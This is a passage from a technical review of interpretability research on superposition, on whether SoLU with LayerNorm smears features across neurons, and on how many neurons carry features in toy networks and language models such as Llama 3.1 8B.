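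One way it did this was to use a neuron that reads one feature with a weight of 2 and another with a weight of −½, and writes to their outputs with weights of ½ and 2. Each feature gets the right value at its own output, since 2 × ½ and ½ × 2 are both 1. But the first feature also adds four times its value to the second feature's output, while the second adds only a quarter of its value to the first's. Another neuron subtracts the large error, and the ReLU on the output sets any negative result to zero.

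Many neurons in the absolute-value network had one primary feature with a large weight and secondary features with small weights. The primary feature accounted for nearly all of these neurons' strongest activations, while their weaker activations were much more mixed. The left/right neuron in Anthropic's SoLU model had the same profile, but the toy network has no softmax or LayerNorm, so this profile alone is not evidence of smearing. The SoLU evidence depends on the activations becoming more mixed after the LayerNorm.

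It is also unclear how far toy results carry over to real models. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition, and the coexistence of clean and polysemantic neurons, to generalize, but they are much less sure about the exact geometry and how it develops in training.

### SoLU in toy networks

Lad and Kostolansky (2023), in *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, repeated the copying experiment with six activation functions, including SoLU. They compressed ten features into five dimensions, two into one, and 200 into 20. With SoLU, every feature in the ten-feature network overlapped with others at every level of rarity, although SoLU might be expected to reduce superposition. They suggest that SoLU is poorly suited to the task because it tends to produce one large output, while the network has to reproduce several independent numbers.

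Lad and Kostolansky also report that SoLU packed nearly 20 features into each dimension when features were rare. That can't be a literal count, because the network had only 200 features in 20 dimensions, or ten per dimension. The measure in the original toy-model paper adds up the squared lengths of the columns of $W$ and divides by the number of dimensions, which counts features correctly only if each column has a length of about 1. If they used the same measure, SoLU's shrinking of its inputs could explain the excess. To reproduce a feature value of 0.5 when the other 199 features are zero, the value entering SoLU has to be about 3.5. Without help from the bias, that requires a column with a squared length of 7, which the measure counts as seven features.

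In an informal repetition with 26 activation functions, SoLU instead produced more superposition than ReLU when features were common and less when they were rare, though with a lot of weak overlap. The difference from the earlier result may be due to training settings, and neither result is strong evidence about SoLU's effect on neurons.

For the smearing hypothesis, the placement of SoLU matters more than these differences. Both projects put it on the output, after the narrow layer, and used no activation function on the hidden layer, so SoLU never acted on the values that carried the shared features. Neither project added a LayerNorm, and no readout matrix followed SoLU. A network built this way can't smear features with any choice of weights.

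*Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) comes closer in that it proposes adding $\ln(\text{SoLU}(x))$ to small image networks, just before each block's output joins the residual stream. The "ln" probably stands for layer normalization, since a natural logarithm would be undefined for negative values. But these are ordinary vision models, and unlike in a toy network, their features are unknown.

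A toy test of smearing would need a network with SoLU on the hidden layer, followed by a LayerNorm and a readout matrix, and a second copy of the network without the LayerNorm. Nobody seems to have published one. The choice of task would matter, because LayerNorm removes the overall scale of the activations. When a single feature is weakly active, the layer would give nearly the same output for 0.1 as for 0.2, unless a bias provided a constant reference. Features that are either present or absent would avoid this problem.

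### A network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons

The toy-network experiment most like the hackathon's test used ReLU neurons and concerned a different suspicion. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) wanted a network that performs more computations than it has neurons, so that they could test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms.

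Their network had 100 rare inputs between −1 and 1, and the target output for each input $x_i$ was $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$. A fixed random matrix $W_E$ gave each input a direction in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, and the transpose of $W_E$ read the outputs back. One MLP layer with 50 neurons sat between the two matrices. The residual stream already carried the $x_i$ part of the target, so the neurons apparently only had to supply the 100 ReLU functions.

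The obvious strategy is to give 50 of the 100 functions a neuron each and ignore the rest. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network's error was lower, at about 0.06. Its computation looked spread across neurons, because it didn't favour any half of the inputs and each function used several neurons that also contributed to other functions.

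Braun and colleagues called their solution "compressed computation" rather than "computation in superposition" because they suspected that it depended less on the rarity of the inputs than computation in superposition should, though they couldn't settle the matter. They had chosen the wide residual stream because the trained network beat the simple strategy in that setting.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the random matrix. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only roughly perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 0.03. The residual stream therefore delivers each input with about 3% of every other active input mixed in, some of it with a negative sign. The neurons have to correct this as well, so their real target is

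$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^{T}W_E$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $M$ is the mixing matrix. Nobody had meant to include $M$ in the task.

With this formula, Bhagat and colleagues could discard the residual stream and train a plain one-layer network on the same target, using any $M$ they chose. With the original kind of $M$, the plain network reproduced the earlier results. A random $M$ gave a similar advantage, and a random symmetric $M$ matched almost exactly. With $M$ set to zero, the network no longer beat 0.0833 on rare inputs.

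To test whether the network needed mixing only to find a good solution, and could then use that solution without it, the researchers trained a network with mixing and then continued its training without it. The loss immediately returned to the level of the simple strategy. They also varied the size of the entries in $M$ from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell as the entries grew to about 0.03, then rose.

### Why extra mixing lowers the loss

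A rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, suggests why an additional task makes the total loss smaller. Suppose one input is active at a time and the neurons respond only to positive inputs, which fits the mostly non-negative input weights that Bhagat and colleagues found. For a positive input, the target is $(I + M)x$, and 50 neurons can reproduce at most 50 independent directions of that matrix.

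Without mixing, all 100 directions are equally strong, so leaving out any 50 gives a loss of 0.0833. A symmetric random $M$ with entries of about 0.03 changes the strengths to between about 0.4 and 1.6 times the original. Leaving out the 50 weakest directions then gives a loss of about 0.048. The network also misses the mixing on negative inputs, which adds 0.015. The total of 0.063 is close to what the trained network achieved. By the same calculation, the best size for the entries is 0.028.

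The trained weights fit this account. Each neuron read from and wrote to directions mostly among the 50 that $M$ strengthens, and the layer as a whole preserved about 50 directions and strongly weakened the others.

Bhagat and colleagues also constructed a network from $M$ alone. They used semi-non-negative matrix factorization (SNMF), which approximates a matrix as the product of two thinner ones, one of which has no negative entries. They used the non-negative factor as the input weights and the other factor as the output weights. Although they had not trained these weights to compute ReLU functions, the network's loss was below 0.0833 over a range of mixing sizes. The loss also fell and then rose as the mixing grew.

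The SNMF network matches the trained network only qualitatively. The trained network reached a lower loss and had more weights close to zero, so the SNMF network doesn't fully explain what training produced. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single training runs without error bars. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) has since made the main result more secure, by training ten networks without mixing and finding that they also learned half the functions and ignored the rest. This confirmation isn't fully independent, because Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers on this network.

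### What a good loss can and can't reveal

In the compressed computation case, the loss was below 0.0833 and the neurons did share work, as reported. But the comparison was flawed, because 0.0833 is the simple strategy's loss on clean targets, and the network had trained on mixed ones. A strategy could exploit this difference to reach a lower loss without any special ability to compute extra functions.

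The argument from restored performance in SoLU models has a similar gap, because adding a LayerNorm changed both what the layer could pass on and how easily it trained. Unlike Anthropic's researchers, those studying toy networks could write down the exact target, set the suspect term to zero and keep everything else the same.

The average loss also does not show how the error is distributed across functions. A network that computes half its functions perfectly can have the same average loss as one that computes all of them moderately well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim distinguished the two cases by measuring the error for each function separately, which is possible when the features are known.

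### Real sharing under a different loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the 100 inputs and 50 neurons but removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixing. They replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily. Suppose a network can either get one function right and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.75. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.13 in the second, so ignoring one function is better. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and 0.63, and partly computing both functions is better.

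Trained this way, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well. Each function used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 functions. The simple strategy's loss was about 28 times the trained network's. The targets contained no mixing, so the network's advantage couldn't have come from mixing, as the earlier network's did.

The researchers then tested whether the choice of neurons identifies the function. They took the activations that one input produced and placed them on the neurons belonging to another input. In every pair they tried, the largest output was the one for the second input. They also replaced the trained weights with a simplified version that kept only the pattern of which neurons each function uses, plus three numbers that set the sizes of the weights. With these weights, the network's loss was only 1.13 times the original.

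This is much better evidence of spread computation than a low loss alone, and it shows that ordinary training can produce such computation. However, active outputs reach only about 81% of their correct value, because reducing them also reduces the interference on all the inactive outputs.

Networks trained on other tasks have also shared neurons. Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, trained a tiny ReLU network to spread its output probability over a few tokens from a vocabulary much larger than the width of its residual stream. Each token had its own small set of neurons, much as a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking set membership, marks each item with a few bits. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of inputs with a limited number of neurons, and described the resulting circuits as dense.

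These networks support only the first part of the smearing hypothesis, that some features are spread over several neurons. They can't show how common such features are in language models, which aren't trained to minimize either the squared error or the fourth power of the error.

Toy networks with known features also show that one possible sign of smearing, being able to read a feature from many small activations together, is not enough on its own. Shi and colleagues describe a mathematical result that a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of inputs from a suitable random, untrained one-layer network, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. A readout from a SoLU model's small activations could therefore recover a combination that the model never uses, so the test would still need an ablation to show that the model's predictions depend on it.

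## How many neurons carry a feature in ordinary language models

Nearly all the evidence on how widely features are spread across neurons in language models comes from models without SoLU, so it too is mainly relevant to the first part of the smearing hypothesis. Published counts range from one neuron to thousands, largely because researchers count different things.

### Three ways to count

Researchers can count how many neurons are needed to detect a feature, that is, to tell from their activations whether it is present. They can also count how many are needed to reproduce a behaviour that depends on the feature when all the other neurons are ablated, or how many must be ablated before the behaviour disappears.

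Suppose ten neurons each have an activation of 1 on French text and 0 on all other text. Each adds 1 to the logit of "le", and without them the logit of "the" would be 2.5 higher than that of "le". One neuron is enough to detect French. Three are enough to make the model choose "le", because 3 is more than 2.5. To stop it from choosing "le", we have to ablate eight, since any three that remain are still enough. These three tests give counts of one, three and eight, although the feature is spread evenly over ten neurons.

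Detecting a feature can also take more neurons than reproducing or destroying its effect on the output. Suppose neuron A fires on French and chess, neuron B fires on French and cooking, and only A affects the logit of "le". We need both neurons to distinguish French from everything else, but A alone is enough to reproduce the choice of "le", and ablating A alone destroys that choice.

The counts also depend on how strict our criterion is. Three of the ten neurons are enough to put "le" ahead, but only by 0.5, compared with 7.5 when all ten are working. Recovering most of that lead takes nearly all of them.

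### Detecting features with a few neurons

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) counts the neurons needed to detect a feature. It uses probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from a model's activations. A *k*-sparse probe may use at most *k* neurons. The researchers varied *k* from 256 down to 1 and tested the probes on text not used to train them. They scored each probe by F1, which is high only if the probe finds most examples of the feature and raises few false alarms.

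They looked for over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all with GELU neurons. The features included the language of a passage, a word's part of speech and a person's occupation. Trying every group of neurons would take too long, so they first kept only the neurons whose average activation differed most between text with and without the feature. For small *k*, they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best group of *k* neurons among those.

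Their clearest example of a feature that no single neuron captures is the phrase "social security", one of 21 compound words they tested, all with meanings quite different from those of their parts. Many individual neurons could distinguish a compound almost perfectly from other phrases that shared one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly than on the compound. Adding up the activations of three neurons in one layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed.

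For instance, each of the three neurons might have an activation of 2 on "social security" and up to 4 on its other phrases. If each of those other phrases activates only one of the three, their activations add up to 6 on "social security" and at most 4 on anything else. The method suits phrases particularly well because only one two-word phrase can end at each token, so two such features are never present at the same position.

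This example also shows that the number of neurons needed to detect a feature depends on what we need to distinguish it from. One neuron is enough to tell "social security" from "social media", but not from all the other phrases in a large collection of text.

Other features did seem to have their own neurons. The researchers found neurons that fired almost only on French, and one that fired on the word "return" only in Go code. Setting a single French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smaller one, and presumably uses many others to predict French. A neuron that is enough to detect a feature may therefore contribute little to the model's performance on text with that feature.

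A probe may need several neurons to detect a feature even when those neurons don't share the feature in superposition. For example, a model might have one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer players. A probe for living female soccer players would do badly with any one of these neurons and well with all three, although each neuron has a single clear meaning. Probes also don't show whether the model uses the information they find.

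The effect of model size depended on the feature. Larger models represented programming languages and facts about people with fewer neurons, but the number needed for compound words and parts of speech stayed about the same. Some features may even need more neurons in a larger model. For example, a larger model might have separate neurons for capitals in abbreviations, code constants and online shouting, where a smaller one has a single neuron for all text in capitals.

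The researchers think that superposition is much more common in the first quarter of a model's layers. Neurons there tend to combine large input weights with strongly negative biases, as toy models predict for neurons that share features. The only MLP layer in solu-1l comes directly after its attention heads, which is the earliest point where a model can combine "social" and "security", so it would not be surprising to find phrases spread over a few neurons there. But that layer also has to do work that a deeper model would leave to later layers.

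### Dictionary learning

A probe can find only the features that a researcher thinks to look for. Bricken and colleagues instead trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find features in a one-layer transformer without choosing them in advance. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, they did this because individual neurons had no consistent relationship to the network's behaviour.

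An SAE takes a vector of activations $x$ and computes a longer vector $f$, whose entries are called latents, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad x' = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Training usually penalizes the difference between $x$ and $x'$, and also the total size of the latents so that only a few are active at once. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a candidate for a feature's direction. This is a form of dictionary learning, in which the columns are the dictionary's entries.

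Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, each a linear combination of neuron activations. At most 512 of these features, about one in eight, could have a dedicated neuron. If the rest are real, they must share neurons.

However, the researcher chooses the number of latents, so 4,000 doesn't measure how many features the model has. A larger SAE tends to split one latent into several more specific ones. The total also doesn't show how many neurons carry a typical feature, because 4,000 features could share 512 neurons whether each used three neurons or 300. Finding that out requires examining the weights in each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Dictionary learning is therefore better evidence for superposition than for the wide spreading that smearing involves.

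### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

As SAEs became popular, many researchers began to trace model behaviour through SAE latents instead of neurons. They were looking for circuits, small sets of a model's parts that together produce a particular behaviour. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues argued that the field had given up on neurons too early, and that circuits made of neurons can be as small as those made of latents.

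Their main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model from Meta with gated MLP layers. It has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 neurons at every token position. The task is to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Three harder versions add a second noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the model has to ignore "cars". For each version, the researchers used 300 sentence pairs to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

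They measured the model's preference as the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. Let $m(M)$ be the average preference in the whole model, $m(\varnothing)$ the preference when all the neurons are mean-ablated, and $m(C)$ the preference when only the neurons in circuit $C$ work normally. The two scores are

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

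where $\overline{C}$ is every neuron outside the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the whole preference. It has a completeness of 0, because removing it leaves nothing. The scores correspond to the second and third ways of counting, but they measure the size of the preference and not just which verb wins. In the earlier French example, the three neurons that were enough to choose "le" would have a faithfulness of only 0.3.

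Testing every possible circuit is impossible, so the researchers gave each neuron an attribution score, an estimate of its effect on the preference, and took the neurons with the highest scores. They first used integrated gradients, which averages the effect of small changes at several points between a neuron's activation on one sentence of a pair and its activation on the other. They then switched to a method called RelP, which calculates

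$$\text{score}(v) = \Delta v \times \frac{\partial m_{\text{replacement}}}{\partial v}$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the difference in the neuron's activation between the two sentences. The derivative comes from a replacement model in which the normalization factors, the attention patterns and part of the activation function stay fixed at their values for that sentence. This avoids some of the noise that the model's nonlinear parts add to ordinary gradients. RelP also halves the derivative at each gated layer, because a gated neuron multiplies two numbers that both depend on the same input, and the layer's effect would otherwise be counted twice. The replacement model is used only to choose the neurons, and the final ablations use the original model.

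With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four versions of the task. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two. The neurons did about as well as circuits of latents from SAEs trained on the outputs of the same MLP layers. With integrated gradients, the neurons had done somewhat worse than the latents. For two models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the paper makes the more cautious claim that neurons are competitive with SAE latents.

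Much of the improvement over earlier work came from measuring neurons before the MLP layer's output matrix. Earlier comparisons had treated the entries of the layer's output vector as the neurons, but those values come after the output matrix, where the axes have no special significance. When Arora and colleagues used the values before the matrix, the circuits became about 100 times smaller, even with integrated gradients. A behaviour can therefore look widely spread at one point in a layer and concentrated at another, so in a SoLU model it would matter whether one counts neurons before or after the extra LayerNorm.

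### How concentrated is the circuit?

Two hundred out of 459,000 is a tiny fraction, but it is far more than one neuron per feature. In the "secretaries near the cars" version, the four highest-scoring neurons at the last noun, just before the verb, have integrated gradients scores of 0.52, 0.36, 0.27 and 0.25, and the twentieth still scores about 0.1. Dozens of neurons contribute to the choice between singular and plural, and none dominates. They may not all carry the same feature, though, because some respond to pronouns, some to verb forms, and some to plural nouns in several languages.

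The averages used in the ablation come from sentences of the same kind, so they still carry whatever these sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb should come next. The attention heads also keep working. The 200 neurons therefore account for the choice between singular and plural, which is only part of what the model needs to produce the verb.

The researchers also studied two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. In the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for conversation, their method found 257 neurons with high scores. They picked 23 by hand and used automatically written descriptions to sort them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for saying a capital. For five of the six groups, multiplying the activations by a suitable constant changed the model's top answer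 in the expected way. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state.

One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a particularly large effect. Changing its activation alone could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 such questions. Hundreds of neurons may contribute to an answer even though changing one is enough to spoil it, so counting how many neurons must be changed to destroy a behaviour can greatly underestimate how many contribute to it.

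Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways to group and describe neurons. The 23 neurons in the Dallas example were chosen from those with the most meaningful descriptions, so the other 234 are probably harder to interpret.

### Small circuits of polysemantic neurons

A small set of neurons can account for a behaviour even if most neurons respond to several unrelated things, because a circuit only has to work on the inputs of one task. Neuron A in the French and chess example would work well in a French circuit as long as the test sentences never mention chess.

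Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features, and each feature uses five neurons. The average neuron then carries 50 features, so it looks highly polysemantic. But a task that depends on four of the features needs at most 20 neurons. Small circuits therefore show that few neurons matter for a given task, but not how many other tasks each neuron serves.

The agreement circuit has neurons of this kind. One activates negatively on plural subjects in English and positively on what seem to be plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Another activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. These meanings all have something to do with grammatical number or reference, but few people would call them a single feature.

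### Do the same neurons matter every time?

Agreement sentences built from templates are unusually uniform. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether neuron circuits stay the same across more varied examples, and whether they are specific to a task. They used five models of up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including two-digit addition, logic puzzles and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution scores. Each task's circuit consisted of the neurons in at least half of these sets.

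The circuits were specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's neurons, depending on the attribution method. When the researchers used whole attention heads and MLP layers as the units, the difference was only 1 to 5 points.

But the neurons varied a lot between examples of the same task. Typically, the shared neurons made up only about 4% of an example's set, compared with roughly 80 to 90% for whole heads and layers. Hardly any neuron appeared in every example's set.

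The 4% figure is partly a result of the cutoff, which keeps 10% of each model's neurons, or 23,000 to 35,000. If the same 200 neurons alone carried the feature in every example, they would still make up less than 1% of each set, and the rest would be neurons with small scores that could easily vary between examples. So low reuse by itself can't rule out a small, stable core. The ablations are better evidence against one, because removing the neurons shared by half the examples had a large effect, but removing those shared by 85% had a much smaller effect.

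Different examples may need different features, so this variation doesn't have to mean that a feature moves between neurons. A question about volcanoes and one about digestion test the same skill but require different knowledge. A further experiment with SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B supports this explanation. The model had to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another. Removing the 256 latents that most examples shared left the accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own most important latents greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name change from one sentence to the next.

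In the same experiment, the task circuits in Gemma 2 2B had an average of 226 SAE latents or 2,242 neurons, with similar effects on accuracy. Much of this tenfold difference, which seems to contradict the finding that neuron circuits are just as small, comes from how the researchers selected the starting sets. They took 10% of all neurons, or about 24,000, but only 10% of the latents that differed between the two versions of an input, or 1,100 to 3,100 per example. The SAEs also represented the residual stream, which includes the output of the attention heads, instead of a single MLP layer. The result shows that a few hundred latents are enough for an effect of this size, but not that thousands of neurons are necessary.

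The choice of attribution method is a bigger problem for any exact count. Li and Subramani used RelP and a version of integrated gradients. For the same task, the two methods' neuron circuits had an average overlap of 0.16, measured as the number of shared neurons divided by the total number of distinct neurons in the two circuits. If the circuits are the same size, only about 28% of the neurons in one also appear in the other. Yet removing either circuit did about equal damage on average. So each method probably misses neurons that matter, and "the 200 neurons for agreement" is better read as one sufficient set than as a complete list.

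### A layer that can use only a few neurons

Another way to find out whether models need widely spread features is to prevent them. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaces each MLP layer with a large pool of neurons, of which the model can use only a few at a time. A small gating network scores the neurons for each token, and the layer keeps the eight with the highest scores. With the earlier notation of $w_i$ for a neuron's input weights and $c_i$ for its output weights, the layer computes

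$$\text{output}(z) = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } 8} g_i\,(w_i \cdot z)\,c_i$$

where $g_i$ is the neuron's score. The full layer adds up several such sums, each with its own pool. The neurons have no activation function at all, so once the gating network has chosen them, the layer is linear.

With equal training computation, the design predicted text about as well as, or better than, ordinary MLP layers, gated layers and other sparse designs. In the largest models, each token used less than 0.1% of the layer's parameters. Adding an activation function made predictions worse, raising perplexity from 18.2 to 21.1 with ReLU and to 20.8 with GELU.

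SoLU and Schug's layer both make neurons compete, but SoLU only shrinks the losers, and the extra LayerNorm can enlarge them again. In Schug's layer, the losers contribute exactly zero and later scaling can't change that, so no feature can be smeared over thousands of neurons on a single token. Schug's results show that good performance doesn't require widely spread activations, at least when the pool is large enough. This is somewhat surprising, because SoLU hurt performance until the LayerNorm was there to undo the shrinking. A SoLU layer has no such pool, so it may benefit more from sharing neurons between features.

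The limit also doesn't make each neuron a feature. Schug interprets combinations of neurons by comparing which ones the layer selects on different tokens, and how strongly. In a small model trained on children's stories, the combination for "dog" resembled those for other animals, and names resembled other names. But for "wore", the closest matches had no obvious connection in meaning. Replacing one noun's gating scores with another's moved the model's prediction partway towards the second noun's usual adjective, such as "slow" for a turtle. Information about turtles could still be spread over several of the selected neurons.

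### What this implies for smearing

Ordinary models do spread some features over more than one neuron, as the first part of the smearing hypothesis requires. The best-documented cases involve few neurons, such as three for "social security". In the earlier worked example, the LayerNorm restored nearly all of an input spread over so few neurons. LayerNorm acts on one layer at a time, so the relevant count is the number of neurons per layer, and even the 200 neurons for agreement average only about six per layer. If SoLU models resemble ordinary ones in this respect, smearing over a handful of neurons is more plausible than smearing over a whole layer.

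The agreement experiment is also some evidence against very wide spreading. The hackathon test of solu-1l removed activations one at a time, so it could easily have missed thousands of tiny contributions. Arora and colleagues removed all the neurons outside the circuit at once, and the model's preference for the right verb hardly changed. If those neurons had together carried much of the information about singular and plural, faithfulness would have dropped.

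But grammatical number is a common and important feature, and in toy networks such features tend to get their own neurons, while rare features share them. A benchmark on agreement may therefore test one of the features least likely to be spread across many neurons. The same bias affects most circuit studies, because researchers choose behaviours that models perform reliably.

These results are even weaker evidence about SoLU models. SoLU changes which representations training favors, so a feature that uses three neurons in a GELU model might use one in a SoLU model, still use three, or, if the literal version of smearing is right, use more. Unlike SoLU models, Llama and the other models in the circuit studies have gated MLP layers, which Arora and colleagues think may make it easier to represent many features with few active neurons. None of these studies examines a model with the extra LayerNorm,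 so they can't show whether it enlarges small activations or whether a model's predictions depend on those enlarged activations.

However, their methods could help test this. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* recommends sparse probes as an automatic way to test whether a new architecture reduces polysemanticity, in place of human ratings like those in the SoLU study. In solu-1l, researchers could train such probes on the same features before and after the extra LayerNorm. They could also find the smallest set of neurons whose activations after the LayerNorm reproduce a behaviour when all other neurons are mean-ablated, then check how active those neurons were before it. Under the smearing hypothesis, some behaviours should depend on neurons that were almost inactive before the LayerNorm.
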